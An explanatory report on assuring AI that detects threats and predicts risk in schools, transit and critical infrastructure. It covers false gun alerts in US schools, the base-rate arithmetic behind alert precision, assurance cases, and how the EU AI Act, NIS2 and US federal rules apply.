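# Assuring AI that detects threats and predicts risk in cities, transport and critical infrastructure

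## What do these systems do, and what does it mean to assure them?

Threat-detection AI is software that examines data from cameras, radar, microphones, industrial sensors or computer logs and sends staff an alert when it finds a pattern that someone has set it to look for. Airports use it to spot cars that wait too long at the kerb, schools to spot guns, railways to spot people or animals on the track, and power and water companies to spot odd readings from the equipment that runs their pumps and breakers. Related products forecast where trouble is likely, suggest a response or carry one out. A system's supplier develops or sells it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a police force, railway or utility. The supervisor is the staff member who reviews the system's output and can accept, reject or stop it.

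Assurance means producing evidence, and an argument from that evidence, that a system is acceptably safe and effective for a stated use in a stated setting. Most of the difficulty lies in showing this for the particular use and setting. A supplier can show that its model recognises guns in test images, but the deployer still won't know whether it will recognise one in badly lit footage from a camera at the far end of a corridor, or what staff will do when they receive an alert.

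### The path of one alert

At 7:04 pm on 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system called Omnilert sent an alert about a student holding a bag of crisps at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police arrived with guns drawn nineteen minutes later. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) sets out the timeline, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. Together, the two accounts cover the alert's whole path.

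The path begins with a sensor, which in this case was one of the thousands of cameras the district already owned. The sensor worked at Kenwood, but the same product gave no alert at Antioch High School in Nashville when a shooter fired a pistol in the cafeteria in January 2025. Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025) reports a district spokesman's explanation that the shooter was too far from the camera. In WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the supplier says that the district chose which cameras would run the software, and that the same camera did alert when police officers later drew their guns. Both accounts put the failure outside the model. Cameras also can't see a concealed gun, as ABC 17 News noted. Misses like these leave no entry in the alert log, so a deployer who studies only the alerts will not find them.

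The next component is the model, the trained software that examines each image. NewsChannel 5's *No metal detectors were in place during the shooting at Antioch High* describes its output as a box around a possible firearm, with a probability. At Kenwood the model was wrong, and explanations for the error differ. The supplier's spokesman, in Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School AI Security*, blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way the student held it. The inspector general concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand had triggered the alert, not the bag. The cause matters because training the model on more pictures of crisp packets won't fix an error caused by the position of a hand. The inspector general also found no bias, reasoning that the software takes no account of race or gender. The student's grandfather disputes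 that finding, and the reasoning is incomplete, because a model with no input for race can still make more errors on some groups than on others. Settling the question would require error counts for each group.

Someone has to choose the threshold, which is the probability above which the system sends an alert. A lower threshold catches more real guns but also produces more false alerts. Some thresholds are easier to inspect than others. At Pune railway station in India, for example, the system alerts the control room when crowd density exceeds normal levels by more than 30%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to identify criminals in 90 seconds at Pune rly station*. That rule depends on the figure for "normal", which could be badly wrong on the day of a festival.

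The alert then has to reach a control room with matching video. The Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, warns that if the video lags behind the sensor, staff who open the feed may see an empty track and record a real trespass as a false alarm. In Baltimore County, the problem was that the Kenwood alert went to too many people. Fifteen received it, ten of them in the police department, but only the district's safety office was responsible for validating or cancelling it. The other school staff on the list received it, in the district's words, "for awareness purposes".

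The human check worked and was quick. By 7:06 pm three reviewers had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. But the principal had opened the alert from a text message, enlarged the video on a phone and missed the second text cancelling it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.

Seven weeks later, in Florida, human review failed to stop a false alarm. A system from another supplier, ZeroEyes, flagged a boy at Lawton Chiles Middle School who was wearing camouflage and holding a clarinet like a shouldered rifle, according to the police file cited in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). ZeroEyes sends such footage to its own human analysts, according to TechSpot, but the school still went into lockdown. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union,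 in an account that the AI Incident Database reproduces, noted that reviewers must decide just after a computer has reported a gun, when seconds may be critical.

The last step is the response on the ground. By the time the Kenwood message reached patrol officers, it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, without the model's uncertainty or the cancellation. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes officers rushing to the scene with guns drawn, a reasonable response to the message they received.

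A correct alert can also fail if nobody can act on it in time. Indian Railways uses cameras and acoustic sensors along 141 km of track to warn drivers of elephants up to half a kilometre ahead, according to India Today's *Indian Railways expands AI system to cut wildlife deaths on tracks*. Whether that is enough distance depends on the train's speed and weight. Financial Express' *AI can spot road risks faster* makes the same point about Indian highways, where a faster alert helps only if a team is free to assess it and respond.

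### Detecting, predicting, recommending and acting

All of the systems so far detect something that is happening now. Atlanta's airport added such detection to its camera network in June 2026. *How AI is used in the Atlanta airport's vast surveillance camera network* (Yamanouchi, 2026) describes software that flags cars that have waited too long at the kerb. Security staff then call a colleague outside to deal with them. Testing a detector means comparing its alerts with what was there at the time. The airport instead estimates that response times for some incidents have fallen to a quarter of what they were. This estimate may well be right, but it doesn't measure how many alerts were wrong or how many cars the software missed.

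Risk prediction forecasts where, when or to what an incident is likely to happen. TrackInspect, a pilot by New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) and Google, comes close to this. It aims to find potential track defects before they disrupt service (MTA, 2025). Over about four months, the prototype's smartphones, fixed to six subway cars on the A line, gathered 335 million sensor readings and 1,200 hours of audio, which a model analysed and track inspectors then reviewed, StateScoop reports. The project partly detects existing wear and partly forecasts whether that wear will cause trouble. The forecast is harder to check because, if a crew repairs a worn rail, nobody learns whether it would have failed.

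Some systems go further and recommend how staff should respond. Clear public examples in security are scarce. The closest example is a digital scanning system for roads in Assam, India, which identifies surface defects, issues repair notices and tracks how long contractors take, according to Financial Express. To assure this function, one would need to know whether crews who follow the notices end up with better roads than crews who plan their own work, not just whether the system finds potholes.

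Some systems act without waiting for human approval. On Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain, intrusion detectors can halt trains. Birds or debris sometimes set them off, and workers then have to inspect the area before service resumes, according to an operator spokesperson cited in Route Fifty's *New York MTA seeks AI subway 'track intrusion' tech* (2026). A presentation to the American Public Transportation Association (APTA) lists the equipment as motion-sensitive panels and optical sensors, so this is conventional automation rather than AI. Still, when any system acts without a supervisor checking first, the evidence for assuring it has to cover the consequences of each wrong action and how staff undo it. This is much harder for AI agents, which can choose among many actions instead of one.

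The word "agent" can cause confusion here because it has two meanings. An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many simulated people or vehicles follow rules. Planners use it to study questions such as how a crowd leaves a stadium. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through tools, with some independence from its user. A supplier offering an "agent-based" security product could mean either. A simulation needs to be checked against real crowds, while an AI agent needs limits on what it may access or change and a record of what it did.

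### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Any detector produces four kinds of result. A true positive is an alert for an event that happened, and a false positive is an alert for one that did not. A false negative is a real event that the system missed, and a true negative is the absence of an alert when no event happened. Trials commonly report two measures based on these results. Recall is the share of real events that the system detects, and precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The two can differ widely because of the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among everything the system examines.

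Suppose a million people walk past a camera and ten of them carry weapons. The system has a recall of 90%, and it sends a false alert for 0.1% of the people who are unarmed.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a weapon | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not carrying one | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | about 1,009 | about 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

Nine alerts out of roughly 1,009 are correct, which is a precision of 0.9%. In general:

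precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alert rate × (1 − base rate))

Improving recall barely raises precision. A system that caught all ten weapons would have a precision of 1.0%. The base rate matters far more. If a thousand of the million people carried weapons, the original system, with the same settings, would reach 47%. Precision therefore depends on where a system is used, and a figure from a test in which half of the images contain guns does not apply to a station concourse. For even half of its alerts to be correct with only ten weapons in the million, the system would have to cut its false alerts from one person in a thousand to about one in 111,000.

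A supplier could also truthfully call this system 99.9% accurate, because it classifies that share of passers-by correctly. But a system that never sent an alert would be 99.999% accurate. The supervisor's workload is a less misleading measure. At a minute per alert, the supervisor would spend about 17 hours checking alerts from the million passers-by to find nine weapons.

The Baltimore Banner reports that Baltimore County's staff have received thousands of gun alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% needed a police response. That share isn't quite the system's precision, because the other alerts may include both technical false alerts, where there was no gun, and operationally irrelevant ones, which are correct as programmed but need no action. The standard example of an irrelevant alert is one triggered by a maintenance worker on a railway track. The Federal Railroad Administration suggests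 a way to switch the warning off during authorised work, which prevents these alerts but leaves that stretch of track unprotected until someone switches it back on.

Rare events also make recall hard to measure. When police tried AI weapons scanners in New York subway stations, about 2,800 scans found no guns and produced many false positives, according to LAist's *Metro is testing out an AI weapons scanner that faced criticism*. The Legal Aid Society called the result a failure, and the false positives support that criticism. But at the base rate in the worked example, the expected number of guns in 2,800 scans is 0.03, so even a perfect scanner would probably have found none. The trial therefore provided almost no evidence about recall.

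TrackInspect has the opposite gap, with a reported recall but no known precision. Route Fifty's *AI could aid public transit track inspections* (2025) reports that the prototype found 92% of the defect locations that inspectors had identified. This is a good recall, but it is measured against the inspectors' own list, which excludes any defect that both the inspectors and the phones missed. Calculating precision would require a count of the places where the model flagged sound track.

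### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers who have to justify confidence in a system write an assurance case. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) quotes the international standard, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved" and an assurance case as a reasoned document that others can audit. As *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains, engineers start with a top claim, use an argument to break it into smaller claims, and continue until evidence can support each one directly. The method is decades old in European safety engineering. It suits machine learning because the usual alternative, showing that the software complies with a standard, did not work for such components, as *Towards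 Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) argued for cars.

An assurance claim has to state the conditions under which it holds. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a full safety case for an emergency brake that recognises pedestrians, and its top claim is only that the recognition component meets its safety requirements within a defined set of operating conditions. The argument then divides into how the engineers developed the component and how they deployed it. Claims about security systems need to be just as specific, because a system that reliably spots people in a closed area may still miss abandoned bags.

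A track-intrusion detector in Los Angeles has enough public evidence for a short assurance case. It uses radar instead of AI, but the argument has the same structure. Sutton and Bernshteyn (2021), in *Platform Track Intrusion Detection System Evaluation*, describe an independent evaluation in July 2019 at Civic Center station, where transmitters and receivers on either side of the track detect anything that falls between them. Earlier tests in Europe had reported no errors. In Los Angeles, transit staff walked along the track and threw a dummy and ten kinds of object from the platform while outside observers recorded the results. The top claim might be that the detector at this station warns train operators and the control room of any person who enters the track from the platform, early enough for them to act and without so many false alarms that staff stop responding.

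| Smaller claim | Evidence from the test | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| It detects people | Alarms in all 60 walking tests and all 60 drops of a dummy | The dummy was overalls around a cardboard cut-out; real falls vary more |
| False alarms are rare | None observed | Most tests took place at night with no passenger service |
| The warning reaches trains | A linked device on a train gave a warning in every test that observed it | Whether a train can stop in the distance that remains |
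| It keeps working | Normal operation at each check before testing | The tests lasted less than a week |

Sixty successes in sixty attempts are not conclusive, because a detector that misses nearly 5% of people would still achieve this about one time in twenty. The row on false alarms is the weakest, because an empty station at night has few of the things that cause false alarms.

In tests with objects, the detector missed a black bag in five of 65 throws and a large cardboard box in two of 62. It never reacted to a hat, a coffee cup or a drinks can, apparently by design, although the manufacturer's documents give only examples of things to ignore, not a rule. Sutton and Bernshteyn declined to call these results a pass or a fail. The system is ready for use unless the transit authority needs it to detect bags and boxes every time, in which case it needs more development.

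New York wants AI to do much more than detect intrusions, and the Los Angeles evidence does not cover the additional tasks. After tests at two Manhattan stations between 2014 and 2019, the MTA concluded that the technology could identify an intrusion but not precisely enough for staff to manage the response. Route Fifty reports that the MTA now wants a system that can also monitor crowded platforms for "erratic movements" and people leaning over the edge, and that a two-year trial at two stations will cost between $10 million and $50 million.

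Live events will give the MTA little data for measuring recall, the share of real intrusions the system detects. New York recorded 1,297 unauthorised entries to the tracks last year across 472 stations, so two average stations would see about eleven in two years. The MTA will have to stage most of the intrusions it needs, and "erratic" behaviour is harder to stage convincingly than a thrown bag. False alerts will be plentiful, and they may stop trains needlessly. Celeste Kirkland, safety director of the transit workers' union, asked whether anyone would want a train to stop because a sensor had seen a rat. Track trespass already delays customers by a median of eight minutes, and by more than 75 when a train strikes someone, according to MTA's *Subway platform barriers* (2026). The MTA should use these figures to decide how many needless stops it would accept to prevent one collision before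 it sets an alert threshold.

Writing down the assurance case also exposes claims that lack evidence. Baltimore County told investigators that administrators had received in-person Omnilert training before the system went live. The inspector general could not confirm this because the district produced no attendance logs.

### Passing on one property and failing on another

Effectiveness is whether the system helps achieve its purpose, such as reducing the number of people hit by trains. Accurate alerts are only part of that. TTC's *Subway Platform Pilot at TMU Station* (2026) describes a pilot that Toronto's transit agency began in September 2026, combining camera-based intrusion detection with platform barriers at one station. If fewer people end up on the track there, the barriers may be the reason, rather than the detection system. New York has already seen an 11% fall in accidental trespass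 at stations with barriers alone. TechSpot reports that officials in Florida declined to disclose whether the $250,000 gun-detection subscription had ever stopped a real threat, so the public cannot judge its effectiveness.

Safety is whether using the system causes harm. After the Kenwood incident, school officials in Baltimore County said that Omnilert had worked as intended. That was true in the sense that the software sent a possible threat for review and the reviewers rejected it, but a student still faced drawn guns. An effective detector can therefore be unsafe to use, and a detector could be safe only because it never alerts, which would make it useless.

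Security means that an outsider can't break into the system, blind it or feed it false data. Accuracy tests don't measure this. Government Technology's *Maryland IG Finds Baltimore Schools Partially At Fault For Hack* reports that the same school district suffered a ransomware attack in 2020, after the state had warned it several times about its servers. The attack came three years before the district bought gun detection, and nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with the cameras since. But a buyer with that history would want evidence about the network as well as the model.

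Lawfulness is whether the deployer may use the system in this way at all. An accurate system can still be unlawful, because European law restricts some uses however well they work. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, says that Hammersmith and Fulham council in London plans to run AI on 500 cameras to detect falls, track vehicles and flag "aggressive" behaviour. Each of these three purposes would need its own justification, even though the cameras are the same. Lawfulness also depends on how footage is handled. Business Today could not establish what retention periods, access rules or independent audits apply to the AI cameras on India's Bengaluru–Mysuru highway, so a correct alert there could still rely on a recording that the authority should have deleted.

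## Which laws and official rules apply?

The most detailed law on these systems is the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from February 2025. It bans a few uses, places heavy duties on others that it classes as "high-risk", and requires little of the rest. Many security systems fall into the last group, including some that can lead police to send armed officers into a school.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later and narrowed a definition that determines which infrastructure systems have those duties. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a marked-up copy that shows the old and new wording together.

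The rules are less extensive elsewhere. The US government has set conditions on how its own agencies use AI, and the UK relies mainly on data protection, equality and human rights law.

### What the EU bans

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has prohibited AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or character traits. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their reliability, behaviour or movements. A police force therefore can't score residents by age, address and family background to decide whom to watch. It may still use AI to support an officer's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

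The word "solely" leaves a large gap in the ban. A tool that combines a profile with one relevant fact, such as a past conviction, may be classed as high-risk instead of banned. The Act doesn't specify how much the tool's prediction must depend on that fact.

Article 5 also bans real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with three exceptions. Such a system compares people's faces or other physical features with a database, without their active involvement, and identifies them with no significant delay. A privately owned station or stadium counts as a public place if an undetermined number of people can enter, even if they need a ticket. Police may use the technology there only when it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

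- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in a serious offence listed in Annex II of the Act, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

Even then, officers may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are seeking. They need permission in advance from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Nobody may rely on the system's output alone to make a decision that harms a person's legal position. The exceptions are available only in member states that have passed legislation to permit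 them.

The force must also complete a fundamental rights assessment and register the system. Both duties otherwise start only in December 2027, but on the wording of Article 5, a force that uses the exceptions now must already meet them.

The ban doesn't cover police who search recorded footage for a face the next day, though that use is on the high-risk list. It also doesn't cover a shop that looks for known thieves for its own purposes, although EU data protection law restricts how the shop may use biometric data. It does cover a railway that runs the cameras for the police, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes work done on a police force's behalf. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

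The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them. Scanning a station for terrorists does not exempt a transport police force, because the Act treats guarding against threats to public security as law enforcement. If the police share a camera network with an intelligence service, the Act still covers the police's use. But if the intelligence service runs its own copy of the same software, the Act does not require evidence that the copy works.

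### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that EU safety law already regulates, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. Three headings in Annex III matter most for security.

The biometrics heading covers remote identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics and recognising emotions. *Annex I*, which the civil liberties group Statewatch extracted from the list, includes the exception for verification, so an airport gate that only checks whether a traveller matches their passport photograph is not high-risk.

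The law enforcement heading covers tools that estimate someone's risk of offending or becoming a victim, tools that profile people during investigations, lie detectors, and tools that evaluate evidence. Each entry concerns a person or a piece of evidence, and none mentions weapons, bags or crowds.

The AI Act's critical infrastructure heading covers only safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so it leaves out railways. Equipment for mainline railways comes under separate EU rail law, and the AI Act affects it mostly indirectly, through later changes to that law. The main EU law on rail equipment excludes metros. If a European metro bought the kind of intrusion detector New York wants, the detector might therefore not be covered by either set of rules.

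The Omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component, which now covers any component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used only for convenience, efficiency, automation or user assistance unrelated to safety. Under Article 6(1b), this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of a safety component.

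A supplier whose system is on the list can still argue that it poses no significant risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves work that a person has already completed
- looks for departures from earlier decisions, without replacing human review
- does only preparatory work for an assessment

*High-risk AI systems*, a guide from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, explains that none of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people. The supplier itself decides whether an exception applies. It must write down its reasons and register the system, though the Omnibus has reduced the information it must register. A buyer should ask for the written assessment, because it may be the only record of why the supplier skipped the other requirements.

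The European Commission published draft guidance on these questions, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May, and its website still referred to the draft in September. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national regulators will probably follow the Commission. The draft predates the final wording of the new definition of a safety component, so its treatment of infrastructure is the part most likely to change.

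### Five systems tested against the list

| System | High-risk? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Left-luggage detector in a rail station | No | Searching a database for the owner's face |
| Live facial recognition | Yes, and banned for police outside the exceptions | Only checking people against their own documents |
| Map of likely crime locations | Usually not | Scoring individuals or single households |
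| Adviser that ranks alarms in a grid control room | Probably | Independent protection that makes its errors harmless |
| Tool used only for cybersecurity | No | Power to switch off physical equipment |

The luggage detector flags an object that stays in place after someone walks away. It does not identify people, and it does not match any of the entries for infrastructure or law enforcement.

By the same reasoning, the gun detector at Kenwood High School would probably fall outside the list if the school were in Europe. The Act's education entries cover admissions, assessment and cheating in exams, not weapons. This seems a weakness in the list, given what followed the false alert at Kenwood.

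It is harder to tell whether software that flags "aggressive" behaviour counts as emotion recognition, which the Act defines as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Software that only detects a raised arm probably doesn't count, but software that infers from the way someone moves that they are angry or about to attack probably does. A city that buys such a product needs to know which of these it does, and can't tell from the word "aggressive" in a brochure.

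Live facial recognition is the simplest of the five to classify. It is high-risk even when a police force meets every condition in Article 5, and also when a stadium uses it to enforce its own bans.

The crime map is not on the high-risk list because it makes forecasts about places. By contrast, the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives the example of a high-risk system that estimates the danger of domestic violence to a particular person. But if a map scores a single address where one family lives, it is in effect a forecast about that family, and the supplier should treat it as one. Even a map of whole streets, though not on the list, can do harm by leading to more police stops for the people who live there.

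The grid adviser is the hardest case. Suppose an electricity control room receives hundreds of alarms during a storm, and the software suggests which ones to deal with first. If staff rely on the ranking and the software puts a burning transformer fortieth, people could be hurt, so Article 6(1b) should apply, even if the supplier calls the software user assistance. The answer is less clear if staff can still see every alarm in its original order and separate equipment cuts the power automatically, because an error might then delay staff without endangering anyone.

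Under the Act, a system's intended purpose also includes what the supplier claims for it in sales material, so a company can't promise that its adviser prevents fires and then classify it as a convenience.

The cybersecurity tool is exempt because Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the definition of safety components. A program that looks for stolen passwords on a water company's office network clearly fits this exclusion. It's less clear whether the program still fits if it can also disconnect a pump controller it flags as hacked, since a mistake could interrupt the water supply. A recital can't override an article, and Article 6(1b) contains no exception for cybersecurity.

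A system outside the list still has to comply with other rules. EU data protection law requires an impact assessment before anyone systematically monitors a public area on a large scale, which would cover a luggage detector running across a station's cameras. Some countries go further. France, for example, passed a special law before police could try algorithmic video analysis. Since August 2026, the AI Act's transparency rules have required deployers to tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, with exceptions for some lawful uses against crime.

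### What suppliers of high-risk systems must show

Article 9 requires the supplier to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The supplier has to identify and reduce risks from normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand. Such thresholds would have helped in Los Angeles, where a track-intrusion detector missed bags and boxes and its evaluators declined to rate that result as a pass or a fail.

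Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the supplier must state the accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum and does not require suppliers to report recall or the number of false alerts per day at the deployer's site, the two figures security staff most need. A supplier could state 99.9% accuracy for the weapons detector in the earlier worked example, even though more than 99% of its alerts were false. It is uncertain whether regulators would accept that figure as appropriate. A deployer can avoid the problem by writing the metrics it needs into the contract.

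Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically so that people can trace what it did. For remote biometric identification, the log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which images led to a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the Act sets only general aims. A log could meet those aims without recording whether the supervisor accepted an alert and why, which an investigator would want to know after an incident like the one at Kenwood.

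Article 14 deals with human oversight. The supplier must design the system so that the supervisor can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use it, or overrule it
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate. The duties in Article 14 concern design and don't require the supplier to measure how many errors supervisors catch, although a regulator could reasonably ask for that evidence as part of risk management.

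Before selling the system, the supplier has to carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses, including infrastructure and law enforcement, the supplier does this itself. Only biometric systems may need an assessment by an independent body, and their suppliers can often avoid that by following approved standards. A CE mark on the grid adviser would therefore mean that the supplier had assessed its own product, not that an independent body had tested it.

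### What deployers must do

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the supplier's instructions, make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a railway moves a camera so that it faces the sun, the railway is responsible for the quality of the input data. Supervisors must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text of the article reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. A control-room worker who recognises a false alert but can't cancel the police response arguably lacks the required authority.

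Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or rights, they must suspend it and tell the supplier and the regulator. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, which could apply when cameras watch station staff as well as passengers. Public authorities also have a registration duty and may not use a high-risk system that its supplier has not registered, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

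Police systems will be registered in a part of the EU database that the public can't see, and critical infrastructure systems in national registers. So someone who wants to know which security AI a city uses may have to rely on procurement records or freedom of information requests.

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. The assessment must describe:

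- how and how often the organisation will use the system
- which groups of people it may affect, and how it could harm them
- who will supervise it
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer then sends the results to the regulator. The Omnibus lets the deployer reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment, and the Commission's AI Office must produce a template questionnaire.

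Critical infrastructure is exempt from Article 27, so a publicly owned electricity company doesn't need a rights assessment for software that advises on running the grid. That seems reasonable if the software examines only voltages and breaker positions. The exemption is harder to justify for a road-traffic safety system that tracks individual drivers, though data protection law would still apply.

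### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse evidence about how its system performs throughout its life. The Omnibus dropped a plan for a compulsory template and gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template. Suppliers will need information from deployers to monitor performance well. For example, a camera company can count the alerts it sends, but only the staff on site know how many were wrong.

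Under Article 73, suppliers must report a serious incident to the national regulator once they establish that the AI system caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so. They normally have up to 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the supplier first, and then the regulator.

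The definition of a serious incident includes indirect harm. If a detector misses a person on the track and a train kills them, the supplier may have to report it. False alerts are more likely to fall outside the definition. Nobody was physically hurt at Kenwood, so a similar event in Europe would qualify only if it caused serious harm to someone's health or broke EU law that protects fundamental rights. Disruption to infrastructure must be irreversible to qualify. Engineers can reverse most power cuts, so on a literal reading many large ones would not count.

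These reports will give regulators incomplete information. Article 73 doesn't require suppliers to report near misses or repeated false alerts, even though these can show that a system is failing before anyone is hurt. A deployer that wants a record of them has to keep one voluntarily or require it in the contract.

### When the duties begin

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, originally due to start on 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes that date as still important, mainly because of the transparency rules. Older guides, including the one from Slovenia's regulator, may still give it as the start date for the high-risk duties.

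| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Bans on individual crime prediction and real-time identification | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 72 and 73 on monitoring and serious incidents | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until December 2027 |
| Other duties for Annex III systems, including Articles 9 to 15, 26 and 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
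| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but they apply only to suppliers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system don't start until December 2027. Suppliers of security AI therefore probably don't have to report serious incidents under the AI Act yet.

The high-risk duties will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. According to the Omnibus's preamble, a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a model by then can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. Public authorities and their suppliers must still comply by August 2030, but a private company that uses an unchanged system has no final deadline.

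This could discourage useful updates. A camera model may lose accuracy as clothing, lighting or the layout of a station changes, a problem known as drift. Retraining is the obvious fix, but the supplier might worry that it counts as a significant change and triggers the full set of duties. The amended law doesn't define how much retraining would count. Regulators should settle this before 2027, in a way that doesn't reward suppliers for leaving an inaccurate model alone.

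The AI literacy duty in Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and was weakened on 27 July 2026. It originally required suppliers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to do their best to ensure that staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. They now only have to take measures to support its development, and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The measures must still suit the staff's knowledge and the people the system affects. A short online course might be enough for a luggage detector. It won't be enough for supervisors of high-risk systems after December 2027, because the Omnibus did not change the stricter rule on their competence in Article 26.

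### What NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive add

Two other EU laws apply to the organisation that runs the infrastructure, whether or not it uses AI. Both are directives, so they take effect through national legislation.

NIS2, the EU's main law on cybersecurity for important services, covers railways, energy, water and many other sectors. Organisations must manage the risks to their networks, including risks from suppliers, and senior managers must approve and oversee the security measures. Organisations must also protect any AI detector connected to a control-room network. NIS2 requires policies for judging whether security measures are effective, so organisations still need some evidence that a cybersecurity tool works even if it isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list. The directive doesn't set a required detection rate.

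The reporting deadlines are much shorter than those in the AI Act. After a significant incident, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report a month after that notice.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals with other threats, such as sabotage, terrorism and floods. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations it covers. Once officially notified, each organisation has nine months to assess its risks and ten months to put protective measures in place, so for many the deadlines fall in 2027. Organisations must normally report a significant disruption within 24 hours and send details within a month. The AI Act uses this directive's definition of critical infrastructure but applies it to a narrower set of uses. RTR, the Austrian regulator, shows the two laws as overlapping circles.

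If attackers disable the alarm adviser at a power company and an outage follows, the company has 24 hours to warn the authorities under NIS2. From December 2027, the adviser's supplier may have to send a separate report under the AI Act if the disruption is serious and irreversible. If saboteurs instead cut a cable, the resilience directive applies to the power company. A control room needs to know in advance who makes each report.

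### Federal rules in the United States

The main federal rules on government use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. It applies to federal agencies. School districts, city police, the MTA and private power companies answer to state and local law and to their sector regulators.

The memorandum places its strictest requirements on "high-impact" AI. Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the definition, under which the system's output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. A US agency therefore has to examine how much its staff rely on the output, whereas a European lawyer starts with a list of uses. The US definition could cover a gun detector that the EU's list misses. However, agencies can try to avoid the requirements by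 arguing that a human decision, rather than the alert, was the principal basis for what followed, though this argument would be weak if the person had a few seconds to look at one image.

US federal agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, monitor them afterwards, train staff and make sure people can intervene. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that they must offer remedies or appeals to people affected by decisions that use the AI. OMB also requires agencies to have a plan to stop using a system that performs badly until it complies. If an agency can't reduce the risks properly, it "must cease the use of the AI". EU deployers must also suspend a risky system, but the US rule has the advantage of requiring a plan beforehand.

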